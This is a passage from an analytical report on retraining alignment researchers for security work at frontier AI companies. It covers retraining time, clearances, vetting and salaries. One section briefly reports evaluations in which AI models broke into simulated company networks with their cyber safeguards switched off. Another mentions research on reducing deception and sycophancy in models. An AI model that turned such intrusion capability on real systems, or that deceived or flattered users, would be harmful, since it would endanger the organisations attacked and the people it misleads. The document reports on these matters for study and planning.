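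MATS has produced cases closer to the one at issue. Yoav Tzfati, one of its fellows, wrote the SL5 standard with Thiergart and colleagues. Other MATS alumni founded Theorem Labs, which uses AI to prove that software has no flaws of a given kind. Both contribute to security, but neither required anyone to become a detection analyst or manage a company's encryption keys.

Nobody seems to have recorded how many months any of these people needed before they were useful. The closest figure is the six-month Google rotation, but the person who did it already worked at Google and knew its systems.

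### Which direction is cheaper

The courses in the table of programmes last a week for security professionals learning about AI and a month for AI researchers learning about security. These lengths are a poor guide to how long retraining takes, because employed professionals can rarely take a month off and organisers have to keep their courses short. A security professional needs more than a week to become an alignment researcher.

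The employer's needs are a better guide, and most of the advertised security jobs treat AI knowledge as a bonus. Even among research fellowships, MATS asks for depth in security or systems and treats machine learning as optional. Anthropic's fellowship doesn't require machine-learning experience either, and has had successful fellows from cybersecurity. A capable security professional can apparently do publishable work on AI within about four months, but there is no comparable evidence that a researcher can run part of a company's defences after that long.

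In an invented example, a company wants someone for a model-facing security job and can train either a researcher or a security engineer. To add up the total time each option takes, it counts an hour of a senior colleague's time as two hours of an ordinary engineer's. Everybody works 40 hours a week.

| | Researcher learning security | Security engineer learning AI |
|---|---|---|
| Study time | 3 months | 1 month |
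| Supervised period | 9 months at 50% of normal output | 3 months at 75% of normal output |
| Seniors' time during that period | 5 hours a week | 2 hours a week |
| Net work in the first year | 2.3 engineer-months | 10 engineer-months |
| Net work over three years | 26 engineer-months | 34 engineer-months |

In the first year, the researcher produces 4.5 months' worth of work (half of nine) but takes 2.25 months of seniors' time, for a net contribution of about 2.3 months. The engineer contributes more than four times as much. If both then work normally for two years, the researcher's three-year total is about three-quarters of the engineer's.

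Different assumptions would change the figures. A researcher who already builds sealed environments for testing models might need a supervised period of only three months, and an engineer who finds probabilistic failures baffling might need longer. But retraining always takes time before it brings benefits, so it is worthwhile only if the new skills remain useful for some years.

### What AI is taking over in security

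AI has recently become much better at breaking into computer networks. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at the attack, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours.

By December the institute had built a much harder network, with stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models some extra access at the start. The result therefore shows what models can do to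 an unattended network, but is weaker evidence of what they could do to a company whose staff are watching.

Even so, models' cyber capabilities are improving fast enough to complicate plans to retrain. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the tasks would become 1.8 times as long during a four-month fellowship and almost six times as long during a year of retraining. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have exceeded earlier projections.

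AI is taking over the easier security work fastest. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol at finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". The flaws that RAND expects SL5 security staff to hunt for are presumably closer to that category, though models may not keep failing at it for long after this September 2026 result.

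Models are also taking over some of the most specialised defensive work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after finding and fixing bugs. Experts once needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating system kernel, seL4. Now that models can write such proofs, a researcher who spent 2024 learning to write them by hand has lost much of the advantage that skill gave.

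A proof covers only the property someone chose to state. For one of the libraries, the proofs show that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. They do not stop a thief who logs in with a contractor's valid password. Deciding what to prove and noticing what the proof leaves out is becoming the scarce skill. *Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis*, a 2026 call for fellows in this area, also describes specification and validation as the new bottleneck.

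Daily defence is harder to automate than attack. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker's agent can try a hundred things and lose nothing when ninety-nine fail. A defender's agent that wrongly shuts down a payment system does the same harm as an attack, so people want to approve its actions.

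AI even creates some defensive work. The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month this autumn (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*), and each organisation that uses the software then has to install the patches without breaking anything. The UK's cyber agency also found that attackers using AI agents were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and warned that organisations have less room for error in basic security (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Knowing how to get a large organisation to do this basic work has kept its value so far.

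### What AI is taking over in alignment research

Alignment researchers face the same problem in the field they would be leaving. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested whether AI agents could invent training methods to reduce ten known faults in models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best methods beat the humans', and starting the agents from human ideas did not help.

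The contest favoured the agents in that the humans had only one attempt to get their methods right. It also covered only faults that a benchmark can measure, and with a benchmark an agent can check at once whether its latest idea has worked. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of alignment research has no such check. Some of its central tasks are fuzzy and hard to supervise, so an automated programme could produce convincing work with a critical error that neither humans nor agents notice.

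Models still seem weak at judging research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for chance. In November, Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* repeated the test with newer models and found no improvement. Two scored near chance and one below it. The test is small, but models showed no sign of progress on it over the same months in which they became much better at attacking networks.

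### Whom automation favours

In both fields, AI is taking over tasks whose success can be tested quickly and reliably, such as breaking into a system, writing a proof that a proof checker can verify, or improving a benchmark score. People still choose the tasks, judge results that no test can settle, and answer for the consequences. Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity*, an industry report, describes a similar shift among security staff, from doing tasks by hand to setting objectives and limits for agents.

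This mostly favours seniors, who have seen enough incidents or failed research projects to tell when a confident answer is wrong. Juniors traditionally learned that by doing routine work under supervision, such as sorting alerts or running somebody else's experiments, but agents increasingly do that work. The supervised period may therefore become harder to arrange as it becomes more important.

A researcher who has never configured a cloud network can ask a model to do it and explain each step, which should cut study time considerably. But someone still has to check the configuration, and the researcher can't yet do so reliably. Unless models become trustworthy enough to need no checking, senior colleagues will have to do it, which offsets some of the time saved.

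Automation gives neither group an advantage in work that depends on people and physical sites. Interviewing a suspected insider, walking round a datacentre, or persuading a research team to give up access it has had for years takes about as long as it did in 2019.

A newly learned skill keeps its value longer the less it depends on particular tools. Knowledge of one cloud provider's settings may be worth little in two years, because a model will handle them better than a person. The habit of thinking like an attacker and experience with live operations should last longer, but they also take the longest to acquire. A bootcamp can teach a good deal about tools in a month but only begin to teach the rest.

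This counts against the long route that Zabel and Muehlhauser recommended, at least for most alignment researchers. A researcher who joined a big company's security team today and needed five years there would be ready at the end of 2031, two or three years after the SL5 Task Force hopes to have SL5 available. A few months of training makes more sense for researchers who already test monitors or contain untrusted models, since they can use most of what they already know in agent security.

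How much alignment research loses also depends on who leaves. Researchers who mainly reduce measurable faults are the easiest for agents to replace, so the field loses least when they go. But security teams may prefer other researchers, because the judgement that agents lack in alignment research is also becoming scarce in security.

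## Security clearances, citizenship and company vetting

Retraining alone does not qualify someone for every security job. Some employers want people who have, or could get, government clearance to see classified information, which depends partly on nationality, family and past conduct. This affects fewer jobs than outsiders might expect, because model weights are commercial secrets and are not normally classified.

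### Four different permissions

People often speak of being "cleared" as if it were a single status. An employee of a frontier AI company may need up to four separate permissions:

- A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may see classified information up to a certain level, such as Secret or Top Secret.
- Access to a particular secret requires a clearance and also a reason to know that secret. Some programmes add a further approval and a briefing. The holder of OpenAI's *Personnel Security Specialist* post keeps track of employees' clearances and of the specific things each employee may see.
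- Company vetting is an employer's own check on a person's identity, history and loyalties.
- Export-control permission concerns foreign nationals. American law can treat showing someone controlled technology as an export to that person's country, even if both people are sitting in San Francisco, and the company may then need a licence. Permanent residents are generally exempt.

Security clearances, citizenship and company vetting don't substitute for one another. A Top Secret clearance doesn't give a retired intelligence officer the right to see Anthropic's weights, and an engineer who protects those weights every day may have no clearance.

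### Getting a clearance in the United States

Nobody can apply alone. A federal agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor the application, as USFCR's *Security Clearance Levels Explained*, a guide for government contractors, points out. A clearance therefore comes with a job, and a researcher cannot collect one in advance to improve an application. The process has five steps:

1. Sponsorship. The employer needs a post that involves classified work, and a company also needs a facility clearance of its own. The applicant must be a US citizen, apart from one narrow exception.
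2. Initiation. The applicant completes a long form about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, money, drug use and any police record.
3. Investigation. Investigators check the answers against records and interview people who know the applicant. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does about 95% of this work for the whole government, according to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office.
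4. Adjudication. Officials weigh what the investigators found and decide.
5. Continuous vetting. Automated checks of public and government records go on for as long as the person stays cleared. An alert, for example about a crime, leads to further investigation.

Employees of frontier AI companies go through this process as contractors. Contractors' staff wait an average of 243 days for a Top Secret clearance and 197 for Secret, according to DCSA figures that ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site, reported in September 2026. Adjudication, which follows the investigation, takes 126 days of the Top Secret wait, more than half.

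Other official figures look much better, mostly because they measure something else:

| What the figure covers | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors' staff, whole process, all cases (2026) | 197 days | 243 days |
| Military, civilian and contractor staff together, whole process (late 2025) | 92 or 104 days | 205 days |
| DCSA's investigation only, fastest 90% of cases (mid-2026) | 40 days | 60 days |

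The second row has two figures for Secret because the government published both for the same quarter, as Jones noticed in *DCSA Processing Times*. According to ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026), that row also includes a very large number of military recruits, which makes the average a poor guide for contractors. Older figures are even less reliable. GAO found that 86% of the timing statistics it analysed for 2024 were inaccurate, and that much of the government's reporting for 2020 to 2024 made the process look faster than it was.

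It is therefore sensible for an AI company to plan on eight months for a Top Secret clearance, twice the length of the longest fellowships described above. The wait may get longer. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, shows DCSA's pending investigations rising from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the middle of the year.

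Incomplete data from government agencies suggest that about 80% of people going through vetting can start work after a preliminary check, before the full process is finished. A company can also give a new employee unclassified work until the clearance arrives, so the delay matters most for jobs where nearly all the work is classified.

Someone who already has a clearance can move much faster. According to the Performance Accountability Council, accepting an existing clearance within the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, takes up to two days. But an unresolved alert from continuous vetting can delay a move to a new contract or programme, and ClearanceJobs reports that contractors have no reliable timetable for when such alerts will be resolved.

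Clearances are common in the United States. By GAO's count, about 5.4 million people were eligible to see classified information or hold a sensitive position in October 2022, about 5 million of them connected with the Department of Defense. ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Top Secret Security Clearance* (2022) gives a narrower count for 2019 of 4.2 million people eligible for classified access, including 1.3 million at Top Secret. Most of these people have no security engineering skills, but if just one in a hundred of the Top Secret holders did, that would be 13,000 people, more than twice a generous estimate of the whole alignment field.

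### Getting a clearance in the United Kingdom

British employers also have to start the process. UK Security Vetting, the government's vetting service, sends back any application without a registered sponsor, according to its guidance for sponsors, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*. The employer first checks the applicant's identity, right to work, job history and unspent convictions, then applies for the clearance level the post requires.

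The two levels that matter most here are Security Check (SC) and Developed Vetting (DV). *National security vetting*, the government's guide to the levels, explains that SC is for people who need regular access to SECRET material, and DV for those who need regular access to TOP SECRET material. For SC, the vetting service looks at criminal records, credit history and the files of the Security Service (MI5). DV adds a full review of the applicant's finances, a detailed interview, and interviews with referees. The government reviews an SC clearance after ten years at most and a DV clearance after seven, but can suspend or withdraw either at any time.

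Residence matters more than citizenship for SC clearance. Applicants normally need to have lived in the UK for the previous five years, but they do not usually need to be British, according to Security Cleared Jobs' *Understanding SC clearance criteria and what applicants need to know*. Departments can still restrict particular posts to British citizens. A German researcher who has lived in London for six years may be able to get SC, but would normally need American citizenship to get a US clearance, even after six years in San Francisco.

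The vetting service aims to complete 85% of SC cases within 25 days and 85% of DV cases within 95 days, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting*. It missed both targets for long periods after mid-2021. In April 2026 a minister, Dan Jarvis, told Parliament that the service was meeting its targets but declined to release detailed times, according to his answer in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026). The targets set no time limit for the remaining 15% of cases, so some can be very slow even when the targets are met. Westminster Brief's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* records an MP's complaint that constituents had lost shipyard job offers while they waited. Britain does not seem to publish the total number of clearance holders.

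### Which security jobs need one

Anthropic does not require a security clearance or citizenship for its engineering post protecting model weights, and says it will try to get a visa for anyone it hires. The same is true of its *Security Engineer, Corporate Security* (2026) post, which covers staff laptops and accounts, and even of its insider-risk investigator post, where government experience is only a plus.

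OpenAI is stricter about some senior roles. Its *Senior Global Security Investigator* (2026) leads investigations, some lasting months, into employees, outside attackers and suppliers. OpenAI wants this person to have an active US clearance "or willingness and eligibility to obtain one". An American without a clearance can therefore apply, although Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese article about the hunt for such investigators, reported that applicants must already hold one. OpenAI sets a similar condition, at Top Secret level, for its *Global Detection and Response Lead*, and it restricted another investigator's post to US citizens because the holder must be able to get a clearance.

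The strictest requirements are for people who deal with the government. Two jobs at Anthropic are examples, though neither is mainly about protecting the company. The *Solutions Architect, Applied AI (National Security)*, who helps defence and intelligence customers use Claude, must have a Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive compartmented information, which is intelligence that only specially approved people may read. The *Software Engineer, Public Sector* must be a US citizen because of legal restrictions on who may do work for government customers, but a clearance is optional.

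| Job family | Clearance and citizenship |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure and product security | Usually no condition |
| Detection, response and threat intelligence | Varies: OpenAI wants a detection lead who has or can get Top Secret, while Anthropic lists Top Secret as a plus for a threat-intelligence engineer |
| Insider risk and physical security | Varies: OpenAI wants eligibility for its senior investigator, while Anthropic sets no condition |
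| Hardware, datacentre and cryptographic security | Sometimes: OpenAI wants eligibility for its trusted-computing researcher |
| Model-facing security | Probably no condition, except on models for classified customers |
| Security policy and standards | Needed to manage classified programmes; otherwise usually not |

The last two rows are based on fewer advertisements than the others, but the general pattern fits what is known about how much classified work the companies do. In August 2026 Anthropic was recruiting only the second member of the team that manages its facility and staff clearances, according to its *Personnel Security Management Specialist*. A team of two would be too small if most of the company's security staff needed clearances.

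### What companies check for themselves

Companies vet candidates for every type of security job, whether or not the job involves a clearance. In a filing before its shares were listed, Anthropic warned that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes this warning and reports another from the same filing, that rival companies and state-backed actors could pressure employees after they join.

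The two dangers need different checks. To catch a false identity, a company has to establish that the person in the interview is the person on the passport, and that the referees are real. It helps to meet applicants in person and to find a former colleague they didn't suggest. An honest engineer can pass all these checks and be blackmailed three years later. To guard against that, the company needs continued monitoring, limits on what each person can access, and a way for staff to report being approached without ruining their careers.

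Michael Evanoff, chief security officer at the camera company Verkada and a former US assistant secretary of state, would go much further. According to Huxiu, he thinks companies whose work bears on national security should examine applicants' finances, social connections and social media, use lie detectors where necessary, and repeat the financial checks after hiring. Financial checks have a clear purpose, since debt makes people easier to bribe. Lie detectors are harder to defend because they often indicate that honest people are lying, so a company that hires hundreds of researchers would lose some good ones.

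Companies also have less information about applicants than governments do. A British SC check includes MI5's records, which no private employer can search. Employment law limits the use of other records, and OpenAI says in its job advertisements that it will consider qualified applicants with arrests or convictions, in line with local laws. Companies partly compensate by restricting access after people join. Constantin reports that OpenAI separates its public and private meeting rooms, and that even senior vice-presidents at Meta need prior approval to visit the building that houses its main AI laboratory.

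A clearance helps a company confirm who someone is, because investigators have already checked the holder's past. It is less useful against commercial theft. Governments mainly want to know whether someone would betray state secrets, and a person who would never do that might still take a training method to a better-paying American rival.

### How alignment researchers fare

Nobody seems to have published figures on alignment researchers' nationalities, so the share who could get an American clearance is unknown. The field recruits internationally and has large communities in both the San Francisco Bay Area and London, which suggests that a substantial share of researchers are not American citizens. For those who are, three features of a researcher's life might cause concern.

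Foreign contacts are the factor most likely to delay a clearance. Under the US guidelines for adjudicators, in force since June 2017, a foreign friend or relative is a problem when the relationship creates a heightened risk of pressure or divided loyalty. A co-author in Toronto is therefore a much smaller concern than a brother in the Chinese army, but investigators need time to tell harmless contacts from risky ones. Security Magazine reported some years ago that US intelligence agencies had trouble clearing people with rare skills for this reason. People with clearances must keep reporting foreign travel and certain foreign contacts, which would be a nuisance for a researcher who attends several conferences abroad each year.

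Past drug use counts against an applicant under the same guidelines, but adjudicators consider how recent and frequent the use was and how likely it is to recur. Someone who experimented at university and stopped years ago has a reasonable chance of being cleared. Current illegal use is a serious obstacle, and so is lying about past use, because dishonesty on the form is a separate ground for refusal.

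Public activism matters less than some researchers may fear. The guidelines on allegiance cover violence, sabotage and illegal attempts to influence or overthrow the government, not signing an open letter that calls for a pause in AI development. An arrest at a protest is a bigger problem. In Britain, the vetting service cancels any application if the applicant has an unresolved police matter, according to *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, so a researcher arrested outside a company's office would have to wait until the case was over.

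Most American researchers can get a clearance, though the process is slow and intrusive. Many mainstream security professionals don't have one either and would face the same wait, so the advantage lies mainly with the minority who already do.

### A foreign expert on attacks by states

Citizenship rules cause the most trouble when the best person for a job is foreign. For example, a Chinese citizen living in San Francisco on a work visa might be among the world's best at finding flaws in the chips that keep model weights encrypted, and might want to help an AI company resist foreign intelligence services, including China's.

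The engineer almost certainly cannot get a clearance. The United States occasionally grants a non-citizen with rare skills limited access to specified classified information, up to Secret level, for a single contract. The government is unlikely to make that exception for a Chinese citizen working on defences against China. Export controls may be a bigger problem. Some of the chip designs could be controlled technology, in which case showing them to the engineer would count as exporting them to China. The company would need legal advice, and perhaps a licence it might not get, before the engineer starts.

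Coercion is also a real risk, because even a loyal employee may give in if a foreign intelligence service threatens parents who live within its reach. Rejecting everyone from a given country is generally illegal in the United States, and it would be a poor safeguard because it would do nothing about the risk from a citizen with gambling debts. Requiring two people to approve any access to the weights protects the company in both cases.

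If export law permits, the company should probably hire the engineer to look for hardware flaws and design fixes, but not give this person sole control over anything important. A cleared colleague could attend government briefings and pass on whatever the agencies allow. This wastes some of the engineer's talent, since they might have understood a briefing better than anyone who attended. The company still gets most of the benefit, because the engineer can find a flaw in a chip without knowing which state is exploiting it.

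### What cleared veterans know

People who have worked in intelligence or military cyber units may have watched the strongest states' attacks from the inside, or carried them out. That experience teaches them things no course can, such as how patient these attackers are, which defences frustrate them, and how they combine bribing a cleaner with exploiting a software flaw. RAND's experts noted that the public rarely hears of such attacks, so engineers without clearances have to infer all this from the few that were exposed.

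Much of the defence does not depend on secrets, though. Limiting access, encrypting weights, isolating networks and removing old accounts are unclassified work, and RAND and the SL5 Task Force have published detailed recommendations for it. Veterans also cannot freely share what they know. A veteran who knows, for example, that a foreign service has compromised a certain brand of network switch may not tell uncleared colleagues why the switches are a concern, and must ask the agency to release a version of the information that the company can use. Agencies sometimes publish such warnings, as they did in September about the copying of American models.

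Their knowledge also goes out of date. People normally lose access to classified material when they leave a government job, even if they remain eligible for it. A veteran who left in 2021 has no inside knowledge of how states now use AI agents to break into networks.

A company defending itself at about SL3 therefore needs a few people with this background, chiefly to decide which attacks to prepare for and to deal with government agencies. Most of its engineering posts don't require that background. The company would need more such people as it approached SL5, where RAND expects national security agencies to help find the most dangerous flaws. An American alignment researcher could get a clearance in eight months, in time for that work, but would still lack the years of watching state attackers that make a veteran worth hiring.

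## What each group earns and what it would take to move them

AI companies pay well for counterintelligence experience. Ma (2026), in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, cites an estimate from the workforce-data company Revelio Labs that most counterintelligence salaries at AI firms fall between $200,000 and $500,000. But salary is only part of what these people earn, and knowing what they earn doesn't tell us what would persuade them to move.

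Base salary is the fixed cash an employer pays each year. Total pay adds bonuses and the yearly value of any shares. Employers usually hand over shares in instalments over about four years, and anyone who leaves early loses the rest. The ranges in OpenAI's job adverts cover base salary, and OpenAI's *Abuse Investigator (National Security)* (2026) lists shares and performance bonuses in addition.

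Reservation pay is the least a person would accept for a given job. It depends on the job as much as on the person. Someone who would do alignment research for $150,000 might refuse a security post with night shifts at $300,000. Pay data only set limits on reservation pay. An engineer who accepts $400,000 might have accepted $250,000, and one who declines $400,000 may want $450,000 or may not want the job at any realistic price.

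### What employers offer

Most of the figures below come from employers' job adverts. METR (2026), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, publishes its salary ranges, as the companies do. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026) quotes the range for METR's new cyberforensics job but attacks the whole idea of the job. The Jerusalem Post reported the top salary for an OpenAI researcher on biological and chemical risks, which is safety work but not alignment research.

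| Post | Yearly pay | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, detection and response lead | $347,000–$490,000 | Advertised base, shares extra |
| OpenAI, senior security investigator | $230,400–$500,000 | Advertised base, shares extra |
| OpenAI, secure manufacturing investigator | $288,000–$425,000 | Advertised base, shares extra |
| OpenAI, insider-threat security engineer | $266,000–$385,000 | Advertised base, shares extra |
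| OpenAI, technical threat investigator | $230,000–$385,000 | Advertised base, shares extra |
| OpenAI, physical-threat analyst | $126,400–$225,000 | Advertised base, shares extra |
| Anthropic, threat-intelligence engineer | $320,000–$405,000 | Advertised range, as reported by Huxiu |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical risk researcher | Up to $455,000 | Advertised, as reported by The Jerusalem Post |
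| OpenAI, investigator of AI self-improvement risk | $288,000–$320,000 | Advertised base, shares extra |
| METR, researcher | $285,548–$503,116 | Advertised base, no shares |
| METR, cloud infrastructure engineer | $285,548–$428,581 | Advertised base, no shares |
| METR, cyberforensics specialist | $402,048–$578,583 | Advertised range, as quoted by Ottenheimer |
| Anthropic research fellow | About $3,850 a week for four months | Stipend, early 2026 |
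| Information security analyst, all US employers | About $125,000 | Survey median, 2024 |
| US federal employee on the main pay scale | Just under $200,000 at most | Legal cap, 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute, technical staff | £65,000–£145,000 (about $88,000–$197,000) | Advertised range, 2025 |

The $125,000 median, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, includes junior analysts and people in cheap towns, so comparing it with an OpenAI range exaggerates the gap. A New York bank probably pays an engineer with eight years' experience much more than the median. Special schemes also let some federal cyber staff earn more than the ordinary cap. Even so, an experienced person in either government would usually get a large pay rise by joining a frontier AI company.

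OpenAI's physical-threat analyst job pays a base salary of at most $225,000, less than the bottom of the range for any other OpenAI security job in the table.

Safety and security posts at OpenAI pay similar base salaries. The maximum is $320,000 and $455,000 for the two safety posts in the table, and between $385,000 and $500,000 for five of the six security posts. Neither safety post is an ordinary alignment research job, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that a company researcher could expect a higher salary by moving to the security team.

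METR offers a cleaner comparison because it has no shares to give anyone. Its salary range for infrastructure engineers starts at the same point as its range for researchers but ends about $75,000 lower. The range for its cyberforensics specialist starts 41% higher than the researchers' range starts and ends 15% higher than theirs ends. Some of that premium may be for seniority and for inconvenience, since METR expects the specialist to spend up to several weeks at a time inside an AI company investigating incidents. The premium still suggests that a mission-driven non-profit expects to pay at least as much for rare security skills as for research skills.

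### Two headline figures

OpenAI advertised the investigator job in February 2026 with a base salary of $230,400 to $500,000, the same range that Huxiu reported. The range may be so wide partly because the job could be in any of four American cities.

OpenAI offered an ordinary insider-risk investigator $140,000 to $275,000 in early 2024, according to Huxiu. The top figure has since risen by more than 80%, partly because the new post requires eight years' experience and the older one required three.

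Huxiu also reported that top corporate security chiefs earn $1 million to $4 million a year including shares. This figure is much less certain, because Huxiu names no source for it and Ma, who relays the same Revelio salary range, does not mention it. It may well be true of a few people at very large companies, but it has little bearing on alignment researchers, who will not enter security at that level.

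金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article, reported that METR offered up to $503,000 and still could not find enough people. METR's own advert confirms the top figure of $503,116, though METR is open to paying "much higher" for very experienced and exceptional researchers.

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR can already raise the money it needs, but that a shortage of people limits its growth. She would ideally make the 35-person organisation many times larger. METR may have plenty of applicants for a job paying half a million dollars and reject nearly all of them as not good enough. In that case, higher pay would help only by attracting people who currently prefer to work elsewhere.

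METR's president, Chris Painter, acknowledged that METR pays salaries close to those at AI companies but offers no shares. He thinks more AI company employees might join if clear regulation gave independent evaluators an established role.

### Are alignment researchers cheap?

People often assume that alignment researchers will accept lower pay because they care so much about the outcome. If so, security teams could hire them for relatively low salaries.

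METR's salaries are evidence that it can't fill its research posts with committed people at a discount. An older advert offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000. A later one, for *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, offered $250,000 to $450,000, and the lower end has since risen to $285,548. The posts may not be identical, but METR would hardly have raised its starting salary by 80% if committed people would accept less. METR now describes its base salaries on its careers page as competitive with those of top AI labs.

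METR's researchers do accept lower total pay, but the difference comes from the shares they don't receive. If a company would have given a researcher $150,000 a year in shares on top of a similar salary, working at METR costs that researcher $150,000 a year. METR is also unusually well funded. A small research group funded one grant at a time probably pays much less, and the common belief may be fairly accurate about its staff.

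It is least accurate about researchers who already work at companies. Fortune (2025) reported that some top OpenAI researchers could earn more than $10 million a year, and that OpenAI had countered offers from a rival, SSI, with retention bonuses of more than $2 million and at least $20 million in additional shares. These figures are for top AI researchers in general, and few alignment researchers earn nearly as much. But ordinary employees can also become expensive to hire away when their company's shares rise.

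Suppose a company gave an alignment researcher $600,000 in shares, to arrive in four equal yearly instalments. If the share price has since tripled, each remaining instalment is worth $450,000 instead of $150,000. A rival that offers the same salary and a new grant of $150,000 a year is offering a pay cut of $300,000 a year. Even a researcher who cares deeply about AI risk may not want to give up that much to change teams.

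Shares that have already vested have the opposite effect. Researchers keep them after leaving, and someone with $3 million in the bank can afford to take a badly paid job. Rising share prices therefore make some people very hard to hire for a year or two and then unusually free to do what they like. This matters more since Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026, which Constantin mentions, because its staff can now see what their shares are worth and should eventually be able to sell them easily.

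Some moves almost require researchers to sell their shares in a former employer. Barnes sold all of her OpenAI shares to minimise any real or perceived conflict of interest with METR's work. A company researcher who joins an independent evaluator may therefore give up future gains on existing shares as well as the chance to receive new ones.

A researcher who accepts $100,000 less than the market rate to do alignment research, because they want to do that work, might demand more than the market rate to manage passwords and keys. Only those who think security matters more than their research, or who would enjoy it more, will accept the same pay cut to join a security team.

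### Does money alone attract security professionals?

People also believe that security professionals simply go where the money is, and many clearly do respond to it. Ma reports that Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who now runs a risk-management firm, told Reuters that AI firms had "snapped up a lot of security talent". The salaries must have helped the firms recruit them.

But money isn't all that matters, because some experienced cyber staff turn down company offers and stay in government for a fraction of the pay. This doesn't prove they are patriotic, since a government job also brings a pension, job security and perhaps a shorter commute. Others who stay have never had an offer from OpenAI. *Mission before money* (2025), a Reuters report in The Star, found that patriotism as well as money was drawing AI engineers to European defence start-ups, but this is only weak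 evidence about security staff.

Open Philanthropy's failed search for a security expert is more relevant, because the funder blamed the job's poor career prospects rather than its salary. An employer can often make up for a dull or isolated job by paying more. Reservation pay measures how much the employer would have to pay, and that may be far above the going rate.

Ottenheimer's objections to METR's cyberforensics post are also of this kind. They mostly concern independence, since the investigators would work inside a company with whatever access it allowed. Ottenheimer is writing as a critic, not as an applicant, but another $50,000 would not win over a security professional who shared this view. People probably choose by pay when they respect both jobs, but pay matters much less to them when they think one of the jobs is pointless.

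### Four people and one post

Suppose a frontier AI company offers the same security job to four people. The base salary is $325,000, about the middle of OpenAI's range for an insider-threat engineer, and shares worth $150,000 a year bring total pay to $475,000. The value of the shares and the four people's current pay are invented but meant to be realistic.

The non-profit alignment researcher earns $300,000, near the bottom of METR's range. The company alignment researcher earns a base salary of $350,000, plus $450,000 a year at present from the shares described above. The bank's security engineer earns $240,000 including a bonus, and the government analyst earns $150,000.

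| Person | Total pay now | Change in cash pay | Change in total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit alignment researcher | $300,000 | +$25,000 | +$175,000 |
| Company alignment researcher, moving to another company | $800,000 | −$25,000 | −$325,000 |
| Same researcher, moving within the company | $800,000 | −$25,000 | −$25,000 |
| Bank's security engineer | $240,000 | +$85,000 | +$235,000 |
| Government analyst | $150,000 | +$175,000 | +$325,000 |

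Company alignment researchers are by far the most expensive group to recruit from outside but among the cheapest to transfer internally. Someone who changes teams within a company normally keeps their unvested shares, so the move costs only the $25,000 difference in salary, which a manager might reasonably waive. A company that wants an alignment researcher on its security team should therefore look first at its own staff, who have already passed its vetting.

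Moving to a rival may involve a delay as well as a loss. According to Fortune, Google DeepMind stops some AI researchers from joining competitors for six to twelve months while paying their normal salaries. A rival's security team that hired one of them would have to wait up to a year for the researcher to start.

The non-profit researcher gains $175,000 on paper, nearly all of it in shares. Someone who distrusts the shares, or expects to leave before many of them vest, might reasonably count the gain as $25,000. The bank's engineer and the government analyst gain a lot even in cash. If they turn the job down, the reason is probably something other than pay, such as having to move a family to San Francisco.

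The example favors the researchers by assuming that they get the same salary as an experienced security engineer. A newcomer who can do only part of the job without help would probably start at or below the bottom of the range. At $266,000 plus the same shares, the non-profit researcher would gain $116,000 in total pay but lose $34,000 in cash. The company researcher would lose $84,000 a year by transferring at that salary.

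If a researcher at a small non-profit earned $150,000, even the starting salary of $266,000 would bring $116,000 more in cash, before any shares. The lowest-paid alignment researchers therefore have the strongest financial reason to move into company security, if a company will hire them.

### Where a donor's money could change a decision

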